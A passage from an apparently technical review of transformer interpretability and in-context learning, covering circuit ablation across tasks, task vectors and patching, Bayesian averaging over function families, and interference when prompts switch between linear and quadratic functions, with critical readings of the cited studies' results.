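A more direct test is to remove one task's circuit and see which tasks the model gets worse at. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

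For each of 1,000 examples, they ranked the components and took the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured the fall in accuracy. The specificity gap is the fall from removing a task's own circuit minus the average fall from removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

They ranked both large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and individual MLP neurons using two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The last column shows how much of the top-ranked 10% for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit.

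| Components | Ranking method | Specificity gap (percentage points) | Overlap with the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

When circuits consisted of heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as removing its own. The damage was usually greater than that from removing the same number of random components of the same types, which suggests that these circuits mattered to nearly every task. When circuits consisted of neurons, each task depended much more on its own circuit than on another task's. But different examples of the same task used largely different neurons, so these circuits covered little of what the model did on any one example.

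The low specificity of the large components is weak evidence that tasks share attention heads. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, but 14 were MLP blocks and only three were attention heads. Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so removing a block can harm two tasks even if they use entirely different neurons inside it. One of the three shared heads attended mainly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attended to whatever words were relevant to the task.

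Li and Subramani also removed only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, where removing the components specific to it eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Neurons may be task-specific partly because the prompts for different tasks contain different text. A neuron that responds to digits will matter for addition but not for a sentence about Mary and John, even if the later steps are similar. Linear and quadratic prompts both contain ordinary numbers in the same format, so neurons that respond to the type of input would not separate these families.

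The ranking method strongly affected which components made up a circuit. When circuits were made up of heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when both came from EAP-IG. Any comparison between families therefore has to use the same method for both, and should ideally be repeated with another method.

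### Universal and specialised heads in GPT-2

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, found a clearer division among individual heads. They studied 12 tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and grouped most of the tasks into four families: comparing numbers, matching subjects with verbs, recalling facts about countries, and tracking gender.

The method computes the gradient of each task's loss and averages it over paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording. For each head and task, it then finds the main directions in which the gradients vary. A head counts as universal if it is important to many tasks and those tasks have similar directions. It belongs to a family if the similarity is mainly within that family, and to one task if no other task uses it in a similar way.

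The universal components were nine heads in the first three layers. The family-specific and task-specific heads were in the last five layers, with almost none in between. This suggests that the tasks share early processing and diverge later, although many heads did not meet the criteria for any of these groups.

Zhang and colleagues tested the groups by keeping only the part of the residual stream that lay in a group's directions and measuring the change in the margin between right and wrong answers. The universal heads raised the margin on all 12 tasks, by 0.86 to 4.51. The heads for facts about countries raised it by 0.59 and 0.82 on the two tasks in their family and changed it by no more than 0.11 on the other ten.

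Other groups were less isolated. Two heads assigned to number comparison improved the two tasks in that family by 0.32 and 0.40 but worsened indirect object identification by 0.50. Zhang and colleagues describe the effects on other tasks as insignificant, but this one is highly significant in their own results. Two heads assigned to subject-verb agreement improved those tasks by 0.53 to 0.80 and also improved two gender tasks by 0.95 and 2.20. Although margins on different tasks are not directly comparable, these effects are too large to ignore.

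Zhang and colleagues grouped the tasks by how similar their gradients were, then supplied the groups to the procedure that classified heads, so the head analysis did not discover the families independently either. Some families also included close variants of one task, such as comparing ordinary numbers and comparing prices, so their use of the same heads is unsurprising. The evidence is better for indirect object identification, where six of the seven heads classified as specific to the task belonged to a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand.

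Heads that look specific to one task may also have a common function. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) looked for heads that make language models favour words from the prompt. Searches using different relations between words found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a core of heads that worked across relations. Transformers often have several components that can do the same job, so two searches can select different heads even when neither set is specific to one relation.

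### A test for separation

A sound test of whether linear and quadratic functions use separate components would remove the set that seems important to each family, one set at a time, and look for a double dissociation, in which each removal harms only the family it targets. If removing the quadratic set harmed only quadratic functions but removing the linear set harmed both, the quadratic procedure might build on the linear one. Researchers should choose the sets using one group of prompts and measure errors on another, so that they don't mistake chance differences for specialisation.

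The damage also has to be greater than the damage from removing random sets of the same number of heads and neurons, preferably from the same layers. Setting an activation to zero can put later layers in states that never occur in training, so repeating the test with average activations is a useful check. Li and Subramani did this and reached the same conclusions.

Removing heads one at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. If Δ(F, S) is the increase in error on family F after removing a set of components S, the interaction between two heads h and k is

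Δ(F, {h, k}) − Δ(F, {h}) − Δ(F, {k}).

If either head can perform the task alone, removing one has no effect but removing both severely harms performance, so the interaction is large and positive. The interaction can also be negative, for example when one head corrects an error that the other introduces, so removing both does less damage than removing only the head that corrects it.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports preliminary evidence of such dependence in a small transformer. Making one head's attention more focused improved its performance when it was the only active head in its layer, but often made the whole network worse when the other heads were active. The imperfect heads seemed to work well together because their errors partly offset one another.

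A single head may not be the right unit of analysis. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposes that one attention operation can be spread over several heads and that one head can take part in several operations, and it cites a constructed example with five operations in two heads. If linear and quadratic functions shared heads in this way, removing whole heads would harm both families, while removing the right combination of directions might harm only one. There is a precedent in the recurrent networks, where removing directions revealed a separation that removing neurons had missed.

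Ablation also needs a comparison with models trained on one family. In He and colleagues' experiments, removing a head would harm both tasks in the two-head model and in the three-head model, even though the two-head model was a compromise between the tasks and the three-head model approximated two independent predictors. Comparing the intact model's performance on each task with that of a model trained on that task alone distinguishes the two cases.

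Even a clear double dissociation could leave open whether the components in the quadratic set fit quadratic functions or only recognise that a prompt is quadratic. The model's errors after these components are removed could help distinguish the two. If the model had lost only the ability to recognise the family, it might respond to quadratic prompts with the predictions of a good linear fit, a pattern that would be less likely if it had lost the fitting procedure itself.

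## How does a trained model represent which family it is in?

A transformer with separate mechanisms for linear and quadratic functions needs an internal signal that determines which one produces its answer. A shared mechanism may also need this signal, for example to switch between using the inputs and their squares. Researchers usually look for the signal as a task vector in the residual stream. The function vectors used to study forgetting are one kind of task vector.

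### Averaging, clustering and patching

To find a task vector, researchers run the model on many prompts for the same task and record the residual stream at one layer and position, such as the last token before the answer. Averaging these activations removes most of what is specific to individual prompts. Subtracting the average over all tasks then leaves a candidate vector for task k,

θ_k = E[h | task k] − E[h],

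where h is the activation. This calculation proves little by itself. Two tasks could have different averages merely because one of them produces larger outputs.

The next step is to check whether activations from individual prompts cluster by task. If a simple classifier can identify the task of new prompts from their activations, those activations must contain information about the task. Plots are less reliable, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can distort the gaps between clusters. As with the probes for forgotten tasks, even a perfect classifier can't show that later layers use the information.

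Activation patching tests whether a model's internal representation of a task affects its output. Researchers copy an activation from a prompt for one task into the model's run on another prompt, then run the later layers. If the model switches to the first task, the activation contains enough information to redirect it. A failed patch is harder to interpret, because the model may store the same information in several places.

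In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 language models question-and-answer prompts for 14 simple tasks, such as finding antonyms. A classifier could identify the task from the activations at almost every formatting token, including the letters Q and A and the line breaks. But when the researchers patched these activations into prompts without examples, only those from a few positions, mainly the colon just before the answer, reliably restored the task. On two counting tasks, even the colon's activation recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models reached with 32 examples.

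Patching also works in small transformers, though less well. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a three-layer model on linear functions of six inputs and replaced the examples in its prompt with a single patched activation, or task vector. The model's squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random guessing, and was somewhat higher than with the examples. Task vectors emerged with only one of the prompt formats they tried, and were often less distinct in deeper models, apparently because the information was spread over several layers.

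A model can also have more than one kind of task representation. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that in one Llama model, the attention heads that produce "lexical task representations" are mostly different from those that produce function vectors.

### How groups of tasks separate

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tracked these representations through training. They trained a 12-layer transformer on linear functions of 16 inputs. The inputs were divided into four non-overlapping groups of four, and each function used only one group. For each function, they picked a group and then random weights for its inputs, so the group corresponds to a family and the weights to an instance. A model that can identify the group has only four weights to estimate and doesn't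 have to search all 16 inputs for the relevant ones.

Although the groups were equally difficult, the model learned to distinguish them in stages. Early in training, it used a method resembling Lasso on all 16 inputs. Prompts from group 1 then formed their own cluster while the other three groups still shared one. Later, all four groups formed separate clusters, and the model's errors approached those of the best possible regression on the correct four inputs.

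Patching confirmed that the clusters affected the model's predictions. Han and colleagues replaced activations in the fifth layer with the average activation for another group. While groups 2, 3 and 4 shared a cluster, swaps among them had little effect, but swaps between that cluster and group 1 sharply increased the error. Once all four groups had separated, swaps between any two of them sharply increased the error. Each average covered many different weight vectors, so it could specify the group but not the particular function. The later layers presumably still computed the weights from the examples.

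Tasks can therefore share a representation at first and split later, but similarity did not determine which groups stayed together in this experiment. Groups 2, 3 and 4 were no more like one another than like group 1, and in one repeat the error fell at the same pace for all four groups.

Another experiment did vary similarity, using eight groups, four drawn from the first eight inputs and four from the last eight, so groups overlapped within each half but not between halves. The two halves separated after about five epochs (an epoch is a fixed period of training), but the groups within each half never fully did. Han and colleagues suggest that the model can use a shared procedure for overlapping groups. However, this training lasted only 50 epochs, and six groups without any overlap had needed about 300 to separate completely, so the overlapping groups might also have separated with more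 training.

### Does clearer separation improve performance?

Han and colleagues measure separation with a task decodability score. They record the activations just before the answer for 100 prompts per task, then predict each activation's task by a majority vote of its ten nearest neighbors. The score is the proportion of correct predictions at the layer that separates the tasks best.

The score depends on which tasks are compared. Addition would be easy to tell from translation simply because the prompts contain numbers, so Han and colleagues compared tasks with similar inputs. One set consisted of six operations on binary numbers, such as AND and XOR. The tasks in the other set were to find the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence.

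In Llama 3.1 8B, tasks with higher scores generally had higher accuracy. Patching in a task's average activation improved performance by up to about 14% on well-separated tasks such as AND, but only about 2% on poorly separated ones such as XOR. Han and colleagues then tried to improve performance by fine-tuning different layers or giving the model a more informative prompt.

| Change | Decodability, parts of speech | Accuracy, parts of speech | Decodability, binary operations | Accuracy, binary operations |
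|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Fine-tuning the first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| More informative prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

They conclude that a clearer encoding of the task improves performance. The results partly support this, but accuracy and decodability do not always rise together. Fine-tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy on binary operations by 40 percentage points but could not have changed decodability, which was measured at an earlier layer. The more informative prompt produced the highest decodability on both sets, but far lower accuracy than fine-tuning the early layers. Recognising a task is evidently not enough to perform it well. Fine-tuning early layers may also improve more than task recognition, since every later layer depends on their output.

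### One circuit for many chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, worked out how a small model builds and uses its task vectors. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. When the set was small, the model memorised the tables and used the prompt to identify the chain.

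In the circuit they traced, the first attention layer combines each state with the one before it, and the first MLP turns the pair into a vector λ(s_(i−1), s_i). The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence:

φ_n = (1/n) Σ λ(s_(i−1), s_i).

This average is the task vector. The second MLP combines it with the current state, s_n, to predict the next one.

The averaging works because chains differ in how often each pair of states occurs, but λ has to be nonlinear. If λ were the sum of one vector for the first state and another for the second, the average would depend only on how often each state occurred. The repeating sequences AABB and ABAB would then give the same task vector even though their transitions differ.

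In the model trained on 64 chains, the task vectors began as overlapping clouds and became separate clusters during training. Identifying one of K equally likely chains takes log₂ K bits, or 6 bits for 64 chains. Gibson and colleagues estimated that the information in the task vectors approached the maximum of log₂ K bits as training went on. This estimate comes from models with other numbers of chains. They excluded the 64-chain model because its estimate fell late in training, probably because of a flaw in the method.

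In the patching experiment, which used 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from another. The model then applied the first chain's transition table to the current state of the second sequence. If that state was 3, it predicted what would follow state 3 in the first chain. The task vector therefore controls which table the model uses, while information about the current state arrives separately.

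This result is also a good reason not to infer separate computation from separate task vectors. The model used the same attention layers and MLPs for all 128 chains, even though each chain had its own transition table. The second MLP may still store different tables partly in different neurons, which tracing whole blocks would not reveal.

### Known and unfamiliar tasks

Identifying a memorised chain does not help with a chain the model has never seen. Gibson and colleagues found that when the set contained more than about 94 chains, the model first developed a different circuit, based on an induction head. This circuit predicts the next state from what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, so it works for any chain.

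Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, examined where these two kinds of inference happen in the residual stream. They trained separate models on rolls of biased dice, linear functions of six inputs, and Markov chains with six states. For each model, three major tasks made up 90% of the prompts and up to 1,024 minor tasks made up the rest. They then tested the models on newly drawn tasks.

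The vectors of the three major tasks formed a triangle, which defined a plane in the residual stream. As a prompt for a major task got longer, the activation moved towards that task's corner. In models trained with no minor tasks, activations for unfamiliar tasks lay close to the plane. In models trained with 1,024 minor tasks, those activations were nearly at right angles to the plane, and these models estimated the new task from the statistics of the prompt instead of matching it to a memorised one.

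The amount of data per task seems to drive the model to stop relying on memorised tasks, although Yan and colleagues link this change to task diversity. Adding minor tasks made each one rarer. When they kept each minor task's share of the data fixed in the Markov experiment, the model still relied on memorised tasks when there were as many as 256 minor tasks. Widening the model from 32 to 512 dimensions postponed the change from about 32 minor tasks to about 390, but did not prevent it.

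They suppressed each set of directions in the middle layers to test whether the two sets had different functions. To find the second set, they searched among directions at right angles to the plane for those whose suppression most harmed the minor tasks. The table shows the share of the prompt's benefit that the model lost. Values above 100% mean that it did worse than with no context.

| Experiment | Plane suppressed: major tasks | Plane suppressed: unfamiliar tasks | Other directions suppressed: major tasks | Other directions suppressed: unfamiliar tasks |
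|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear functions | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

This is a double dissociation. Suppressing the same number of random directions reduced performance on unfamiliar tasks by only 2% to 3%. The search for directions did not use major tasks, so it was not set up to spare them. But the method subtracted up to two and a half times the activation's component in the chosen directions, a stronger intervention than removing the component, which would mean subtracting it once. The dissociation also disappeared in the last layers, where both kinds of inference feed into the same prediction.

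The search covered only directions perpendicular to the plane, so the right angle needs a separate test. Even without that restriction, two random planes in a 128-dimensional space would usually be almost perpendicular. If overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between two planes, it is 1 for identical planes and averages 2/128, or about 0.016, for random ones.

Yan and colleagues therefore searched again without the restriction, using the Markov model with 1,024 minor tasks. At many points in training, they looked for the two directions that mattered most for unfamiliar chains and compared their overlap with that of 2,000 random planes. Early in training, the overlap was 0.08 to 0.14, five to nine times the random average. It fell to between 0.014 and 0.026 while the model learned to handle unfamiliar chains.

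Training therefore moved this computation out of the plane. But the final overlap was no smaller than chance, so there is no sign that training pushed the two sets of directions further apart than unrelated directions would be. Some information about unfamiliar chains also remained in the plane, where an activation's position reflected which major chains the unfamiliar chain resembled.

Pretrained language models show a similar pattern. Yan and colleagues studied 12 models on word tasks such as translation and finding antonyms. After one example, an activation's position relative to five task vectors identified the task little better than chance, but after four examples it identified the task correctly at least 97% of the time. Unusual variants, such as answers spelled backwards, stayed mostly outside the subspace of the ordinary tasks in 11 of the models. Yan and colleagues did not intervene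 on these models, so the evidence is observational.

Some tasks may have no task vector. When each task was a particular string of brackets scattered among random symbols, a small transformer's activations retained the whole sequence of brackets so far and did not form a stable summary of the task.

### From task vectors to families

Each chain, die or linear function in these experiments is an instance within a family. Yan and colleagues' double dissociation is between memorised and new instances, so it doesn't show that a model would keep linear and quadratic functions apart. Han and colleagues' groups are closer to families, but all their functions were linear.

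A signal for the family could also control a shared computation. Suppose an activation c is 0 for linear prompts and 1 for quadratic ones, and the model computes

u = (1 − c)x + cx²,

squaring each input separately. The same attention heads could then fit the weights to u in both cases. Prompts from the two families would form distinct clusters, and patching c would switch the model from one family to the other. A model with an entirely separate set of heads for each family could give the same results, so telling the two designs apart requires disabling the heads themselves.

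Language models may contain components that adjust to the task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) suggests that when tasks share an attention head, the task can change which facts the head responds to and how it affects later components. Similarly, *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* reports that a relation's family adjusts the common core of heads instead of replacing it.

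Overlapping activations also do not prove that task families share a computation. Han and colleagues trained a transformer on linear, sparse linear, LeakyReLU and quadratic functions, and it learned all but the quadratic ones. Activations from the different families overlapped heavily. They attribute the overlap to a common regression method, and report that the three learned families relied on many of the same heads. But LeakyReLU functions treat negative outputs differently from ordinary linear functions, so a model that is accurate on both must distinguish them somewhere, perhaps in other layers or in directions that contribute little to the distance between activations.

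Han and colleagues report the opposite result for a mixture of linear, cubic and sinusoidal functions, where each family forms a clear cluster. However, they cite the same plot as evidence for both mixtures, so it is unclear whether either result is reliable.

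## When the family is uncertain, does the model choose or average?

When a short prompt doesn't make the task family clear, a model could commit to the more likely family or blend the predictions of both. Blending is the better strategy for a model trained to minimise squared error, so a blended answer to a short prompt is not evidence of a compromise solution.

### The Bayes mixture predictor

For a prompt with examples D and query x, the Bayes mixture predictor averages the families' predictions as follows:

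prediction = Σ_i P(family i | D) · m_i(D, x),

where m_i(D, x) is the best prediction if the family is i.

Suppose a prompt is linear with probability 0.9, in which case the correct answer is 2, and quadratic with probability 0.1, in which case it is 5. The Bayes mixture predictor outputs 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, which is always wrong but has an expected squared error of only 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 2.7² = 0.81. Predicting 2 is right nine times out of ten but has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 3² = 0.9. If training penalised absolute error instead of squared error, 2 would be the best prediction.

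By Bayes' rule, a family's probability is proportional to its share of the training data times the likelihood of the examples under that family, averaged over all its functions. Suppose the families are one-input functions, wx and wx²/√3, with w drawn from a standard normal distribution and both families equally common. If the only example is (3, 1), both families fit it exactly. But outputs at x = 3 have a standard deviation of 5.2 for quadratic functions and 3 for linear ones, so quadratic functions are less likely to give an output near 1. The probabilities are therefore about 0.63 for linear and 0.37 for quadratic. For a query of x = 1, the families predict 0.33 and 0.11, and the mixture predicts 0.25. A second example will normally rule out one family and end the averaging.

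Error above that of the Bayes mixture predictor is a possible sign of a compromise, especially once the examples have settled the family.

### How closely transformers track it

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a model's expected error into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of the Bayes mixture predictor. The posterior variance is the Bayes mixture predictor's own error. In the example above, a model that answers 2 has a Bayes gap of 0.3² = 0.09, and adding the posterior variance of 0.81 gives its total error of 0.9. Better training can reduce only the Bayes gap, while more examples in the prompt reduce the posterior variance.

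They proved that uncertainty about the family fades exponentially with the number of examples, k. Beyond the error due to the difficulty of the true family itself, it adds at most

5B² [ ((1 − α)/α) e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) e^(−Ck) ],

where B is the largest possible output, α is the true family's share of the training data, T is the number of families, and D is the average evidence that each example provides against the closest rival. C is a constant that also depends on how reliable this evidence is. A rare family starts at a disadvantage. If it makes up 5% of the data, the initial odds against it are 19 to 1, and if each example typically improves its odds by a factor of e (about 2.7), it takes three examples just to draw level.

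The theorem assumes that every new example favours the true family by at least a fixed amount on average. This excludes some pairs of families, such as sparse and dense linear functions with noisy outputs. A sparse function is a special case of a dense one, so once the dense fit is close to the true weights, further examples barely distinguish the two. Both families then make almost the same predictions, so uncertainty about the family has little effect on the output.

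To test the theory, Wakayama and Suzuki trained a 12-layer transformer on two families with five inputs. One was linear in the inputs, and the other was linear in their hyperbolic tangents, which flatten out large values. After training on 12.8 million prompts, the model had a Bayes gap below 0.01. Such a small gap is good evidence of averaging, because a model that always picked the more likely family would differ much more from the Bayes mixture predictor on ambiguous prompts. After three or four examples, the transformer was almost as accurate as a Bayes predictor given the family in advance.

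These families were unusually easy to tell apart, though. The weights averaged 3 in the linear family and −3 in the other, so the model could often identify the family from the signs of the outputs, without detecting any curvature. This would not work for linear and quadratic functions whose weights average zero.

A harder experiment added a third family, linear in x·|x|, and varied the noise in the outputs. The table shows squared errors at the lowest and highest noise levels.

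| Noise | Examples | Probability of the wrong families | Transformer | Bayes mixture predictor | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | not reported | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 1 | not reported | 23.94 | 22.43 | 6.12 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9.3% | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

With one example, the transformer's error was close to the mixture's and far above the oracle's, as expected when the family is uncertain. After five low-noise examples, the wrong families had an average probability of only 0.1%, yet the mixture's error was still eight times the oracle's. A few prompts with misleading examples probably account for most of this difference, since the families' predictions can differ greatly.

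The transformer's error on those five-example prompts was 43% above the mixture's. Either a compromise between the families or imperfect training could cause this. Wakayama and Suzuki compared the transformer with formulas, not with transformers trained on a single family, so their results can't distinguish between the two causes. In the two-family setting, the Bayes gap generally shrank as the training prompts became longer or more numerous, which suggests that some of the gap came from incomplete training.

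### Outside and between the families

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, also found that transformers lose almost no accuracy when they must identify which of their training families a task belongs to. Their main model was the same size as Garg and colleagues' and trained on an equal mixture of dense linear functions of 20 inputs and sparse ones with two nonzero weights. With 16 examples, too few to determine a dense function, it was about as accurate on each family as a model trained only on that family. Results were similar for other proportions, as long as neither family was too rare, and for mixtures of linear functions and small neural networks.

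They then tested functions between the two families. The model's predictions matched the sparse specialist's on very sparse functions and the dense specialist's on dense ones. With about four nonzero weights, the predictions fell between the two.

The exact Bayes mixture predictor would not average here, although this behavior resembles Bayesian averaging. The outputs had no noise, and a function with two nonzero weights cannot exactly fit 16 examples of a function with four, so the dense family would have a probability of 1. The transformer seems to have treated the sparse family's close but inexact fit as partial evidence for that family. Training did little to discourage this because it almost never included such functions.

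Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on straight lines and cosine waves with a single input, then gave it examples from a weighted sum of the two. When one part dominated the sum, the model made reasonable predictions from that family, but when both parts mattered, its predictions were erratic. Averaging over families doesn't solve this problem, because the Bayes mixture predictor averages the predictions of lines and waves, and neither fits examples from a sum.

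The model also failed on waves with extreme frequencies, which training had hardly covered. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion training prompts would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model still handled fairly rare frequencies well.

On the mixture of dense and sparse functions, a model with 1.2 million parameters did about as well on dense prompts as the main model with 9.5 million, but significantly worse on sparse ones. This could be negative transfer in the smaller model, or small models may simply be worse at sparse regression. Small models trained only on sparse functions would have distinguished the two explanations, but the comparison did not include them.

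A later study, *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that training on sums of two waves can greatly improve a model's predictions on sums of four. One model trained on five families of waves, and another trained on four of those families plus sums of sin x and sin 2x. The researchers then tested both on sums of all four waves, which neither had seen. After 31 to 40 examples, the first model had a squared error of 0.184, about half that of random guessing, while the second had an error of 0.0007. The second model was slightly worse on single waves, but its error there was only about 0.00004.

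Training on one kind of sum therefore taught the model to fit others. Products were harder, and training on one kind of product reduced the average error on products after 11 to 20 examples by only about half. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned only on single waves also struggled with combinations, so large-scale pretraining did not remove the need for training on them.

### Prompts that switch families

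When all the examples in a prompt come from one function, their order carries no information, so the Bayes mixture predictor ignores it. Training only on such prompts doesn't reward a model for giving recent examples more weight than earlier ones. Rød and colleagues tested what happens when the function changes partway through the prompt.

They trained transformers on linear and quadratic functions in blocked, cumulative and interleaved order, with one function per training prompt. At test time, a prompt began with up to 20 linear examples, continued with up to 20 quadratic ones, and ended with a quadratic query. They also tested the reverse switch. They tested each combination of lengths on 1,000 batches of prompts with new functions.

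With no linear examples and more than two quadratic ones, the error was almost always close to zero. Adding linear examples at the start raised the error, and adding quadratic examples after them lowered it again, though each additional quadratic example helped less. When there were few quadratic examples, the first few linear ones caused most of the increase in error. When there were many, the error rose more evenly with the number of linear examples.

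A model that weighs every example equally would show much the same pattern. Suppose it fits one quadratic function to the whole prompt by least squares. For any given squared inputs, the linear outputs are as often positive as negative, so on average they point to quadratic weights of zero. With n_L linear and n_Q quadratic examples, the fitted weights are then roughly n_Q/(n_L + n_Q) of their true size, and the squared error as a share of the average squared output is about

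(n_L / (n_L + n_Q))².

After ten linear examples, the error is 69% with two quadratic examples, 25% with ten and 11% with twenty. With two quadratic examples, the first two linear examples raise the error from zero to 25%, while increasing the number of linear examples from 14 to 16 adds about two percentage points.

This rough calculation also fits an odd result from the blocked model. When very few quadratic examples followed the switch, a small number of linear examples sometimes reduced the error. Rød and colleagues suggest that the linear examples push the model towards quadratic functions with smaller weights, which are safer guesses when there is little evidence.

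The blocked model, which trained on quadratic functions last, recovered fastest from linear examples, followed by the cumulative model and then the interleaved model. After a long run of linear examples, additional quadratic ones barely helped the interleaved model. The calculation cannot explain this ranking. The amount of quadratic training does not explain it either, since quadratic functions made up half of both blocked and interleaved training but only a quarter of cumulative training.

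Forgetting may explain the blocked model's advantage. Its error was much higher when a prompt switched from quadratic to linear functions than when it switched the other way, while the other two models did about equally well in both directions. A model that has partly lost the ability to fit linear functions may be less likely to treat a prompt as linear, so a run of linear examples would mislead it less. But this doesn't explain why the cumulative model recovered better than the interleaved one, since both could still fit both families. The error bars cover variation between test prompts, not between training runs, so the ranking might change if the models were retrained.

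The blocked model's poor performance on linear functions comes from its weights, so it persists in every new prompt, whereas earlier examples hurt performance only while they remain in the prompt. Rød and colleagues cite work by Coleman, Hurtado and Lomonaco in which a chat model answered questions about short stories. Its accuracy fell from 100% with one story in the prompt to about 75% with eight, but removing older stories kept performance stable.

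### Averaging over earlier tasks

*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* mathematically analyzes interference within a prompt. The prompt contains M examples of each of several linear functions, one function after another, and the model is a single layer of simplified attention without softmax. These tasks all belong to one family, but the same averaging could affect different families.

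With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and long prompts, the model's estimate of the current function's weights approaches the average of the weights of all functions so far. For function t, this adds an error of

‖ (1/t) Σ_(s≤t) w_s − w_t ‖².

If a prompt first gives examples of w·x and then equally many of −w·x, the two functions average to zero and the model predicts zero for every query. More examples of each function reduce random variation in the estimate but leave this bias unchanged. But if the earlier functions resemble the current one, their examples can improve the estimate.

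The same averaging produces a kind of forgetting. The first function determines the whole prediction at the start but contributes only about a fifth of it once the prompt contains five functions.

The study measures forgetting by how much the prediction for an earlier function changes, but a changed prediction is not necessarily a less accurate one. The final query in the regression experiments also has no label showing which function it belongs to. A model that applies the latest function may therefore have matched the query to the wrong function rather than forgotten the earlier one.

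Tests on a 12-layer transformer supported parts of the theory. Errors rose as the angle between the functions' weights increased. With more examples, error on the first function fell steadily, while errors on later functions often rose before they fell.

Another result is less convincing evidence of interference, because unfamiliar prompt lengths could also explain it. With five sparse linear functions in one prompt, the error on the fifth jumped from 0.33 to 0.85 (on a scale where 1 is the largest error) when the number of examples per function rose from seven to nine. The researchers attribute the rise to interference, but the errors on the third, fourth and fifth functions all jumped when the total number of examples reached about 40. The models were trained with Garg and colleagues' procedure, in which prompts had at most about 40 examples.

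In a test on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompts contained examples of classifying sentiment followed by an equal number of examples of classifying news by topic. With one example of each, the sentiment example cut accuracy on news from 74% to 58%. With 19 of each, the sentiment examples made almost no difference. The model had much more trouble returning to sentiment after the news examples. Its accuracy on sentiment was then 47% with one example of each and 54% with 19, compared with more than 90% without the news examples.

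The model was no more accurate on sentiment than guessing between the two possible labels would be, even though the prompt named the task before the final query. It may often have answered with a news topic, which would mean it chose the wrong family instead of averaging, but the reported accuracies do not show which wrong answers it gave.

### Training on switches

The theory covers one layer of simplified attention, and Rød and colleagues trained their models only on prompts without a switch. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, 2026) trained transformers on prompts that switched from one linear function to another. Each prompt had 30 examples, with the switch at a random point between the 10th and the 20th.

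The best predictor for these prompts is again a Bayesian average, this time over possible switch points:

prediction = Σ_k P(switch after example k | D) · m_k(D, x),

where m_k uses only the examples after the switch. Dudley and colleagues found that transformers closely tracked this predictor when they did not know exactly when the switch would come. Their error rose sharply at the switch, to almost ten times that of a model with no examples, then fell within several examples. They were also less accurate than an informed model before the switch, because they had to allow for the possibility that it had already happened.

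A transformer given the exact switch point in its input matched a formula that fits only the current function's examples. Its error still rose at the switch, but only to the level expected with no examples of the new function.

Dudley and colleagues proved that a transformer with enough attention heads can approximate the Bayesian average over switch points as closely as desired, so attention does not make interference from earlier examples unavoidable. The proof does not show that training will find such a solution, but the experiments suggest it can, at least for switches within the linear family. If the switch were from linear to quadratic functions, the model would also have to infer which family comes next.

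Using examples from before a switch is sometimes better than ignoring them. In another experiment, the second function's weights were almost exactly the negative of the first's. When the switch point was known, a transformer used the old examples to predict the new function, and its predictions closely matched those of a Bayesian formula that accounted for how the two functions were related.

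## What reduces interference, and at what cost?

Training on prompts that switch functions can reduce interference within a prompt, but reducing interference in the weights requires other methods. Developers can change the training data, restrict weight updates, give task families separate parameters or use a different training method. Among the options covered earlier, gradient surgery often does no better than a well-chosen fixed mixture, and a wider network requires more computation for every example.

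### Replaying old examples

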